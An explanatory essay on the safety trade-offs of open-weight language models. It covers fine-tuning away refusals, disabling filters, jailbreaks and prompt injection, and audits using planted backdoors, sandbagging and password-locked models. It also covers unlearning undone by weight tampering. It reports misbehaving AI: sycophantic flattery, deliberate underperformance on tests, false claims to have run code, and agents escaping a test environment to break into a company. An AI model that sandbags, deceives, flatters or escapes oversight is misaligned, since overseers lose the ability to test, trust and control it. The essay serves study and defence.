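# Open Model Weights: What Safety Researchers and Attackers Each Gain

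## What access to a model's weights makes possible

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, and a language model has billions of them. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, count Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 among the open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's Claude are closed, meaning the weights stay with the developer and customers send requests to the developer's computers.

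Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it, inspect and alter its internal activity while it runs, and compute gradients through it, which show what small changes would push its output in a chosen direction. Customers of a closed model can do little of this. Safety researchers rely on all three abilities, as do attackers who want help with something the developer trained the model to refuse. Much of the dispute over open weights is about which group gains more.

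### One request, from input to output

The smallest version of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from 2024, is simple enough to follow through a single request. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) gives the model's size as about 2.6 billion weights in 26 layers. In an example featured on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, the model has to supply the next word after "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is".

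Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 256,128 entries. This request becomes ten tokens plus a marker for the start of the text. For each token, the model looks up a row of 2,304 numbers in a table, which alone contains about 590 million weights (256,128 × 2,304). The eleven rows then pass through 26 layers. One part of each layer mixes information between positions, so that information about "Dallas" can reach the row for "is". Another part transforms each row separately. After the last layer, the model compares the final row with every entry in the table to score each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. "Austin" gets the highest probability. For a longer answer, the model appends the chosen token and runs the calculation again.

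The model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a request. Unlike the weights, they change with each request. This request produces about 659,000 of them (26 × 11 × 2,304), counting only what each layer passes on. A person who only receives the answer "Austin" sees none of these, but a person running the model can record and overwrite them all. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, altered the activations for this request. Damping the activity that seemed to stand for Texas changed the answer to Albany, the capital of New York. Damping the "capital" step produced "Texas", and adding activity associated with California produced Sacramento. Lin regards the first two results as strong evidence, though not proof, that the model gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas. To find such patterns, researchers train an auxiliary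 model that represents the activations as a small number of active "features", each ideally standing for one recognisable concept. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, published free software that uses these features to trace an answer back through models of up to 14 billion weights.

Gradients come from training. A common measure of error on this request is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. At p = 0.5 the error is 0.69, and at p = 0.9 it is 0.11. The gradient of L contains one number for every weight: the rate at which L changes when that weight changes slightly. A basic training step moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

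new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient)

Developers repeat such steps over enormous amounts of text, two trillion tokens in this case. (The small Gemma 2 learned to match a larger model's probabilities instead of the single correct token, but its training used gradients in the same way.) Developers can also hold the weights fixed and calculate the gradient with respect to the input. The gradient then indicates which changes to the input would make a chosen output more likely.

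Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The Gemma Team fine-tuned their model on pairs of prompts and responses, then trained it further using a second model that scored its answers. They chose the recipe to make the model more helpful while limiting harmful output. Developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests at this stage. The effects of this training are stored in the same 2.6 billion weights as the model's factual knowledge, and another round of fine-tuning can change those weights again.

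### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

A model's training to refuse certain requests is a built-in safeguard. External safeguards, which sit outside the weights, include filters that screen requests or answers, monitoring for misuse, and bans on abusive accounts. A developer that keeps its weights private can enforce these because every request passes through its own computers.

The user of an open-weight model decides what software runs around the weights. A filter is a separate program, so a user can avoid it by not starting it, which takes no special skill. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools valuable to release alongside a model but trivial for its users to disable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the same about content filters. The developer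 also can't monitor or ban the user, who has no account with it and sends it no requests.

Removing a built-in safeguard takes some work, because the attacker has to change the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that doing so is much easier with open-weight models than with closed ones, but that many users will lack the skill or the motive. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make removing them laborious.

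Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. Z.ai can add filters to its own hosted service, but those filters don't cover copies run elsewhere, and the company cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

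### Levels of access

Black-box access to a model means sending inputs and seeing only the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal quantities, such as token probabilities. White-box access gives full use of the model's activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain it. Most current evaluations by outsiders use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns these categories into three access levels for outside evaluators, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the one before. It matches the levels to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods.

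| | AL1: black-box | AL2 adds: grey-box | AL3 adds: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries and outputs, including written-out reasoning; versions from earlier in training; a version without training to refuse; the option to switch filters off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks tokens; token probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and raw scores; fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines; direct access to the filters |
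| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training; the developer's standing instructions to the model; brief statements about internal tests; safety measures and how well they perform | Settings and tool configurations used in deployment; detailed descriptions of internal test methods | A breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; the data used for safety training |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

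In practice, access has been more limited than the table describes. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that as of January 2026 none had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

Downloading an open-weight model gives a researcher all the access to the model itself listed in the top row of the AL3 column, with no deadline. It does not supply what is in the second row. Most of the prominent open-weight models that Zingg and colleagues list come without their training data, and a researcher studying one of them may know less about how it was made than an AL1 evaluator knows about a closed model. The researcher also gets to keep a copy of the weights, which no access level requires, since developers could in principle let outsiders run white-box methods on weights that stay on the developers' own systems.

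### What outputs alone cannot settle

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) is an influential argument for giving auditors deeper access to models. An audit is a structured check of a system for particular risks. The paper's premise is that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so their results depend heavily on which ones they choose. Testing can prove that a failure exists, but it provides little evidence that there are none. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor who sees only outputs also cannot tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a separate filter.

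They argue that white-box access helps because it allows stronger attacks, closer study of the model's internal workings, and fine-tuning that reveals dormant abilities. One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who sees only outputs can look for pandering by comparing the answers given to self-described conservatives and liberals. Access to activations also lets the auditor check whether the model internally represents which kind of user is speaking. If it does not, the auditor has much better grounds for ruling out that form of pandering.

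Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue for less access. They treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, partly because an output is unambiguous evidence about the system that produced it, and partly because the same test still works after the developer changes the system's internals. They would give auditors more access only where the question requires it, and would determine that by writing the audit as a statistical test, with the claim and the tolerable error rates fixed in advance.

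In a recent experiment, how much access an auditor needed depended on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what they could see, how many queries they got and how large they were. When the task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people, deeper access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while using a larger auditor cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. This makes sense, since the gap between the groups is a difference in the classifier's outputs. When the task was to catch a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another, an auditor that saw only the final prediction did no better than guessing, however much data it had.

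The third task was lie detection in four open-weight language models. The score is the chance that the auditor rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. Auditors given 3,000 transcripts and no activations averaged 0.90. Auditors who also had the activations from one layer reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Adding more layers barely improved the score. But even auditors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from their training.

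At least for reading activations, Casper, Kolt and colleagues were right about some questions and overstated the case for others. Goyal and colleagues did not let their auditors fine-tune the target model or compute gradients through it, and the 2024 argument relies on those two operations as heavily as on reading activations.

### The same operations, unequal gains

Casper, Kolt and colleagues want auditors to have methods that include attacking the model and fine-tuning it to draw out harmful abilities. An attacker would want the same methods. There is good evidence that safety researchers and attackers perform the same operations on open weights, but it does not follow that they benefit equally.

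What matters for the second statement is marginal gain:

marginal gain = what a group can do with access − what it could already do without it

A researcher and an attacker can use the same tools on a model and gain different things. If each fine-tunes it until it stops refusing, the attacker has the compliant copy they wanted, while the researcher has learned that the safeguard fails, which protects nobody until someone repairs it. Zingg and colleagues explain that repair is hard because light corrections to a model are unreliable and sometimes only hide the flaw, retraining from scratch is expensive, and an attacker has no reason to install the corrected version. They conclude that the lack of a robust, cheap way to patch models limits how much openness currently helps defence, but that better tools could change this.

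The imbalance can also run the other way. Activations raised the average lie-detection score from 0.90 to 0.98, a real gain for someone trying to catch a deceptive model. They offer much less to a fraudster who wants the model to lie, because an instruction may be enough. In the main setting of that experiment, the lies came from models whose instructions told them to deceive. (Altering activations is more useful to attackers than reading them.)

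"Defenders" also covers two groups: safety researchers, who study the model itself, and people who use a model to protect other systems. Their needs can differ widely, as an incident in July 2026 shows. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI agent system broke into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff had more than 17,000 logged events to analyse and first turned to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the model that had refused none of SaferAI's tasks, on their own servers and did in hours what would usually take days. The analysis sent no attacker data or stolen credentials outside the company. The staff needed a capable model that would answer their requests and that they could run privately. The disclosure mentions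 no use of gradients or activations and no retraining.

In the same incident, safety researchers needed to study the intruders, which turned out to be OpenAI agents that had escaped a testing environment. An open copy of GLM-5.2 did not help them do this. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand, and they could not query the main model involved.

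## What decides whether attackers or defenders gain more

Publishing something dangerous can help both people who want to misuse it and people who want to stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that decide which effect is larger. It covers AI research in general, including papers, code and weights, and focuses mainly on deliberate misuse. It leaves out the economic and scientific benefits of publishing, so a publication could help attackers more than defenders and still be worthwhile.

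### The GPT-2 dispute

The paper grew out of an argument about GPT-2, a language model that wrote plausible text, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. It then published the versions in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and the public later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) puts the gap between the announcement and the release of the largest version's weights at 264 days.

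OpenAI's critics also drew on ideas from computer security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, defended publishing his team's language model, arguing that researchers need such tools to expose and guard against misuse. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that others could study the threat and build detectors. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and published their copy to show that a malicious group could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected to a delay of several months because software makers often get about one month to fix a flaw before it is disclosed.

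Shevlane and Dafoe accept that such arguments often hold for software, but they object that AI researchers were assuming, without checking, that AI resembles software in the ways that matter.

### Who gains something new

An attacker gains little from the publication of a technique they would soon have worked out alone or learned from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this factor "counterfactual possession" and apply it to defenders too. Facebook employs many AI researchers, so it may be better placed than any attacker to discover how someone could misuse AI on its platform. A public warning also adds little if the danger is already obvious.

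Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. OpenAI used a version of the argument six years after the GPT-2 dispute, when it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reasons that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to matching them. This is a fair estimate of what one release adds, but it works badly as a rule for every developer, because each release raises the baseline for judging the next one and many small steps can add up to a large one.

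The balance also depends on what each side can do with a publication. People have to notice and understand it, and they may need money, equipment or expertise that it does not supply. Some knowledge that helps one side also helps the other. For example, the design of a detector can show attackers how to evade it.

Together, these two factors imply that people of middling ability gain most, because the most capable attackers would have worked out the knowledge themselves and the least capable cannot use it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone". Where it falls depends on the type of knowledge. Even very capable attackers gain from reading about a discovery that only a handful of scientists could have made, and beginners gain too when someone publishes a finished program for exploiting a flaw.

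Commey expresses part of this as a formula. Suppose a group without access to a model finds an adequate substitute at an average rate of λ per year. The capability that a release has added for that group after t years is then:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Commey calculates a group's gain from a model's release as q·e^(−λt), where q is how useful the model is to the group and e^(−λt) is the probability that the group would still have had no substitute after t years. In the illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, so they would wait an average of about 1.05 and 1.43 years for a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both (q = 1), the adversaries gain 0.39 after one year and the defenders gain 0.50. Casual attackers with no other route to the capability gain almost 1.00. If adversaries are slow to find a substitute (λ = 0.2) and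 defenders are fast (λ = 1.5), the adversaries gain more than the defenders, 0.82 against 0.22.

Withholding a model does delay casual attackers, but it might do little to delay a state agency that can steal the model or build a substitute. It might also leave a small hospital's security staff without one. The balance depends on how much harm or protection each group produces, which nobody has measured. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with built-in safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, and permanently controlled access in 18.3%. The share for controlled access fell to 7.7% when Commey narrowed the assumed ranges and rose to 32.3% when he widened them. Because the results depend on these assumptions, the comparison is more useful for identifying what to measure than for choosing a policy.

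### Finding a fix and spreading it

The remaining factors concern defenders only: how many more people will look for a fix once they know of the problem, whether a good fix exists, and how easily it spreads. In software, all three favor defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically.

In other fields, publishing this kind of knowledge helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems one building at a time. Every attempt at a vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV, has failed, so knowing how to make such a virus may not help anyone protect against it. Nuclear engineering favors attackers even more, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone design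 a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe think misuse of AI is often harder to fix than a software bug because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no software update can change the fact that people recognise each other by voice. A detector might have to monitor calls, and would sometimes flag real ones. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. The Grover team found that after its detector filtered out the fake articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to catch unless the detector trained on many of them.

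A fix doesn't protect anyone until it is installed. Some have proposed giving selected defenders a model before the public gets it. Suppose these defenders need two years on average to deploy protection, while adversaries need three months to find a substitute for the model. Commey calculates that even with a one-year head start, a representative defender would then have only an 11% chance of being protected before an adversary has the capability.

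Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication reduces security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They based this on a comparison of fields and did not measure harm. Their conclusion also covers a wide range of publications, some of which help attackers much more than others do.

### When the release is a working model

Model weights come ready to use, whereas readers of a research paper still have to turn its idea into something that works. Shevlane and Dafoe expected scientific insight to help the most capable groups, code to help less capable ones, and weights to help those who could not afford to train a model. People can use downloaded weights without knowing how they were made, which extends the Goldilocks zone towards beginners.

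Hardware limits who can run a model. The smaller gpt-oss model runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, so a good personal computer can run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that misuse of the largest open-weight models will mostly come from well-resourced groups. Some of its contributors work at Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, so they have a commercial interest in the question, but their point about hardware is sound.

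The need for hardware is weaker protection than it looks, however. As Zingg and colleagues point out, any company with the hardware can host an open-weight model and sell access to it. An attacker could rent access instead of buying chips, although a careful host might notice the misuse. Tse and colleagues themselves warn that a single altered copy can spread to many users, so only one person needs whatever skill it takes to remove a safeguard.

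Defenders also gain more from a working model than from a paper. A small security team can use the model on its own systems, as Hugging Face's staff did with GLM-5.2. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that attackers already use AI agents and that open source is the fastest way to give defenders the same capabilities. Safety researchers benefit differently, because they can study the model's internal workings.

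A model can also have flaws of its own, such as a safeguard that fails when someone words a request in a particular way. Defenders responding to a paper about voice fraud can only try to protect people from fake voices, but with a flawed model they can also try to fix the flaw. Much of the optimism about openness comes from the hope that defenders will repair models as readily as programmers repair open-source software.

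### The case for openness

Advocates of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and change, argue that enough independent reviewers will find every bug. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) extends this argument to fixing bugs. It divides security work into detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response and spreading the patch. An open community can share all four tasks, whereas a closed product depends on one company for all of them.

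*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) explains why secrecy often fails for software even though armies rely on it. Swire imagines a pit on a path, covered with leaves. It may catch the first intruder, but anyone who survives or sees the fall can tell others where to step. Software resembles a pit that thousands of people can test every day with almost no effort. Its makers should assume that attackers will discover any hidden defences, and build defences that work anyway. Letting outsiders test those defences makes them stronger.

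This reasoning applies to closed models too. Any customer can send thousands of requests to a closed model and learn from the failures, so keeping the weights private does little to protect a weak safeguard. Zingg and colleagues note that attacks through ordinary requests already succeed at high rates in many cases. Releasing weights therefore helps these attackers less than it would if closed models were secure.

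But Swire makes an exception for surveillance. A hidden camera does not reveal itself when it records an intruder, so it can keep working through repeated attacks. He doubts that security alone justifies openness about surveillance. When a developer keeps its model's weights closed, its monitoring works like such a camera, but someone testing a downloaded copy of an open model can fail as often as they like without the developer seeing.

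Swire developed the argument in a 2004 article. According to the summary in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the case for open source assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to other people. Swire argued that any of these assumptions can fail in practice. The record is mixed even for software. Zingg and colleagues cite research that found no significant difference in the number or severity of flaws between open and closed programs, and cases where flaws in open-source code went unnoticed for years.

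### Four differences from software

Zingg and colleagues then ask whether the comparison with software holds for language models. They consider the most favourable case, in which a developer publishes the training data and code as well as the weights, and find four differences.

The first is limited reproducibility. Anyone can rebuild many open-source programs from their code and check that the result matches the official version bit for bit. Model training involves randomness, so the same data and code will almost certainly produce different weights, and few organisations could afford to repeat the training anyway. Researchers have verified the training of a model with about a billion weights, but the method is not yet practical for the leading models. Users therefore have to trust that the published data and code produced the weights they downloaded.

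Models are also harder to patch than software. A software patch often changes a few lines of code, but a model's flaw doesn't correspond to a short list of weights. Even a repair that works is hard to distribute, because there is no established way to send updates to copies of a model, and people who run one offline may never hear of them. An update may also not fit a copy that has been fine-tuned, or may break the changes made to it.

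The third difference is who bears the harm. A software flaw mostly endangers the people who run the software and their customers, so the people who run it have a reason to install the patch. If a model helps someone make a weapon, the victims may never have used the model, so they cannot protect themselves by updating it.

Last, models have low interpretability, meaning that people struggle to work out from the weights what a model will do. Programmers write code for other people to read, but reviewers of a model face billions of numbers and more training text than anyone can check closely. A few malicious documents in that text can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Low interpretability makes flaws harder for defenders to find, but it may also frustrate attackers, who can't be sure what their planted documents will do.

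Limited reproducibility and low interpretability mainly weaken the claim that openness lets users verify a model. The other two differences are the decisive ones for safeguards.

### Why jailbreaks favour the attacker

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Zingg and colleagues judge that, for jailbreaks, openness currently "tips in favor of the adversary". Access to the weights makes attacks more likely to succeed or reduces the resources they take. Developers can learn from the same attacks, but this helps little while repairs take a lot of resources and attackers can keep the unrepaired copy.

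The benefit of a repair depends heavily on who installs it, as an example with invented numbers shows. A software product and an open model each have 1,000 users and a flaw that causes 100 harmful incidents a year. In both cases, 90% of users install a repair that works perfectly. The software's users are companies, and the flaw gives each a 10% chance of a break-in each year. The model has 990 ordinary users and 10 abusers, each of whom harms 10 outsiders a year.

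| Invented example | Software bug | Jailbreak of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm | The companies running the software | People outside the user group |
| Incidents a year before the repair | 100 | 100 |
| Who installs the repair | 900 companies | 900 ordinary users |
| Who keeps the flawed version | 100 companies | 90 ordinary users and all 10 abusers |
| Incidents a year after the repair | 10 | 100 |

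Harm from the software bug falls in proportion to the share of users who update, while harm from the jailbreak falls only when abusers update. If 99% of users installed the jailbreak fix and the remaining 1% were the 10 abusers, there would still be 100 incidents a year.

The example makes the model look slightly worse than it is because it assumes that every abuser already has a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which significantly hinders many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. If 4 of the 10 abusers had not yet downloaded the model and could find only the repaired version, the number of incidents would fall to 60.

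The argument for secrecy is much weaker for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions on a web page so that another person's AI agent will, for instance, buy an overpriced product. The victim is the person running the agent, who has the same reason to install a fix as a company running buggy software. Patching the model is still difficult, but each user who installs a working fix is safer.

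Zingg and colleagues argue, less convincingly, that finding a flaw is now mostly a matter of how much computing power someone will use, and that attackers may be willing to use more because they benefit directly. Some surely are, but large developers have far more computing power than most attackers and a commercial reason to find flaws in their products. The argument about old copies does not depend on this claim, because one successful attack on a copy that nobody can recall is enough.

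### What research on open models gave to closed ones

Zingg and colleagues concede that researchers learned much of what they know about the flaws and security of language models from work on open weights, then applied it to closed models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), developers of closed models also often adopt techniques and risk-reduction practices that originated in work on open models.

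Findings from open-weight models can also affect closed models. If a researcher finds a weakness in an open-weight model, a repair to that model would reach few abusers, but the developer of a closed model could use the finding to protect all its customers at once. Some attacks developed on open weights also work on closed models. Counting only the harm and repairs on the open model would miss both effects.

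They also concede that ordinary users can scan an open-weight model for known flaws and add their own safeguards, and that jailbreaks may not cause much concern at the current level of capability, though they expect the risk to grow with more powerful models. They reject any simple rule that open or closed models are safer, and call for research to measure how much risk each kind of openness adds. Their judgement on jailbreaks rests on a review of earlier work and reasoning about incentives. It is persuasive about who can benefit from a repair, but they do not estimate how much harm open weights have caused or prevented.

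### Withdrawing a model

Sometimes the best response to a flaw is to withdraw the model, which a closed developer can do in days. On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a closed model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. By Sunday the company had noticed the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to install anything to get the restored version.

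OpenAI's standard tests of the update had looked good before release, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The flaw became clear only after the public had the model. If OpenAI had published the weights of that version, it could have offered a better one but could not have removed the first.

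OpenAI faced that limit with gpt-oss in August 2025. Before the release, it therefore fine-tuned the larger model for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, as an attacker might. It concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for "High" capability. By March 2026, when Casper and colleagues contrasted the two releases, people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

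Permanence helps safety researchers somewhat, because they can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same downloaded weights, whereas a closed developer may change or retire the version they studied. But it also leaves the developer of an open-weight model with only one chance to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers require extra precautions at lower capability levels for open-weight models than for closed ones.

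## Retraining the model

Fine-tuning repeats the basic training step on data that the holder of the weights chooses:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss on the chosen data

The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of the answers in the training data, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. Each training step makes those answers, and others like them, more probable. The calculation is the same whether the answers are helpful, false or dangerous.

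In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets of flawed answers, such as incorrect financial advice. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained on a control with the same prompts but sound answers, using the same settings and random seed. Any difference between a flawed model and its control should therefore come from the answers. Someone who wanted a model that gives ruinous financial advice would need only the training on flawed answers, while the researchers also needed the controls to measure the effect of those answers.

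### Planting a flaw to test an audit

When auditors find nothing wrong with a model, the model may be sound or their methods may be weak. Researchers can tell these apart by training a flaw into a model and checking whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can find it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. For each behaviour, they trained one version of the model on 6,000 conversations, half of which displayed the behaviour, and another on documents describing invented tests in which the behaviour had appeared. These models often confessed when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train each one not to confess, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

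An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its flaw. It made 16 attempts per model with each of 13 sets of tools, for more than 11,000 investigations in total. Using ordinary chat, it identified the flaw in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered activations did worse overall than this one, and one did much worse than ordinary chat. The researchers needed access to the weights to build the test, but that access helped the investigator little.

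Success also depended on how the flaw was introduced. The best tool worked more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents but added little on models trained on conversations. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training may resemble neither kind, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often auditors would catch one.

Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed. They built the test on open-weight models and published the results of their training, so other groups can try new methods on the same flaws.

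### Drawing out what a model hides

A model can also hide an ability by scoring lower on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often fully restored an ability without the password. It sometimes also unlocked other abilities, including ones behind different passwords. The method was less reliable without good demonstrations, which is a problem if a model's hidden ability exceeds what any human can demonstrate.

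Restoring a hidden ability was easier than identifying the models that hid one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that concealed their abilities, and another team tried to identify them under time pressure. The second team classified one of five models correctly at first, and two of five once it could train them. Yet a single correct demonstration from the right kind of task restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. Identification was hard partly because an honest model may also improve after training, so improvement alone does not prove that a model was hiding something.

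Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, try to solve this by making the training deliberately weak. With enough training, almost any model will learn almost any behaviour. If the researchers update only a small share of the trainable weights, a model that already has the behaviour should pick it up sooner than one that doesn't. They measure:

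recovered share = score after training some of the weights ÷ score after training all of them

(For the larger models, "all of them" means all the weights in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original ones fixed.)

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to do so. Kane and colleagues' test prompts did not reveal this behaviour, which earlier researchers had found only with a large automated search for prompts. Training on examples of the behaviour with 5% of the adapter's weights gave a recovered share of 0.64. The share was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had ever drawn from the model. The method also distinguished seven of the AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from.

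An auditor using this method doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour, but still has to guess which behaviour to look for. The method is a promising way to confirm a suspected behaviour, but Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

### Checking what a model has forgotten

Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge by training it to do badly on one subject while keeping its other abilities. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the knowledge was gone. They applied eight unlearning methods to an 8-billion-weight Llama model to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They saved versions at different stages and added one published model, for a total of 65. They tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change only the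 input and six that tamper with the model's activations or weights.

To compare the methods before any attack, they used a score that rewards forgetting the target subject and penalises forgetting anything else:

unlearning score = (drop in target knowledge − drop in general ability) ÷ (original target score − score from guessing)

A method called representation rerouting cut accuracy on the biology questions from 0.70 to 0.26, and guessing would give 0.25. It reduced general ability by only 0.01. Its score is (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96 out of 1.

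| Share of biology questions correct | Before attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

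An auditor limited to inputs would have concluded that representation rerouting worked almost perfectly. Fine-tuning undid it, and every other method that left the model usable, within 16 training steps. The method in the last row held up much better, but its models struggled to write fluently. (Training that resists retraining has a literature of its own.)

There is evidence that the fine-tuning recovered biology the model still knew. If it had instead taught the model the biology again, the test would show only that the model can learn. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), researchers fine-tuned unlearned models on ordinary web text, and in most cases about 100 steps fully restored the lost performance. They concluded that unlearning had taught the models to filter their answers and had left the knowledge in place. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*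 (2026) supports this with evidence from the weights. When unrelated training brought back an erased concept, the weights consistently moved back along the path they had taken during the erasure. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the right standard of comparison, a model that never saw the material. Harmless training should not produce the knowledge in such a model, so if it does in an unlearned one, the knowledge was still there.

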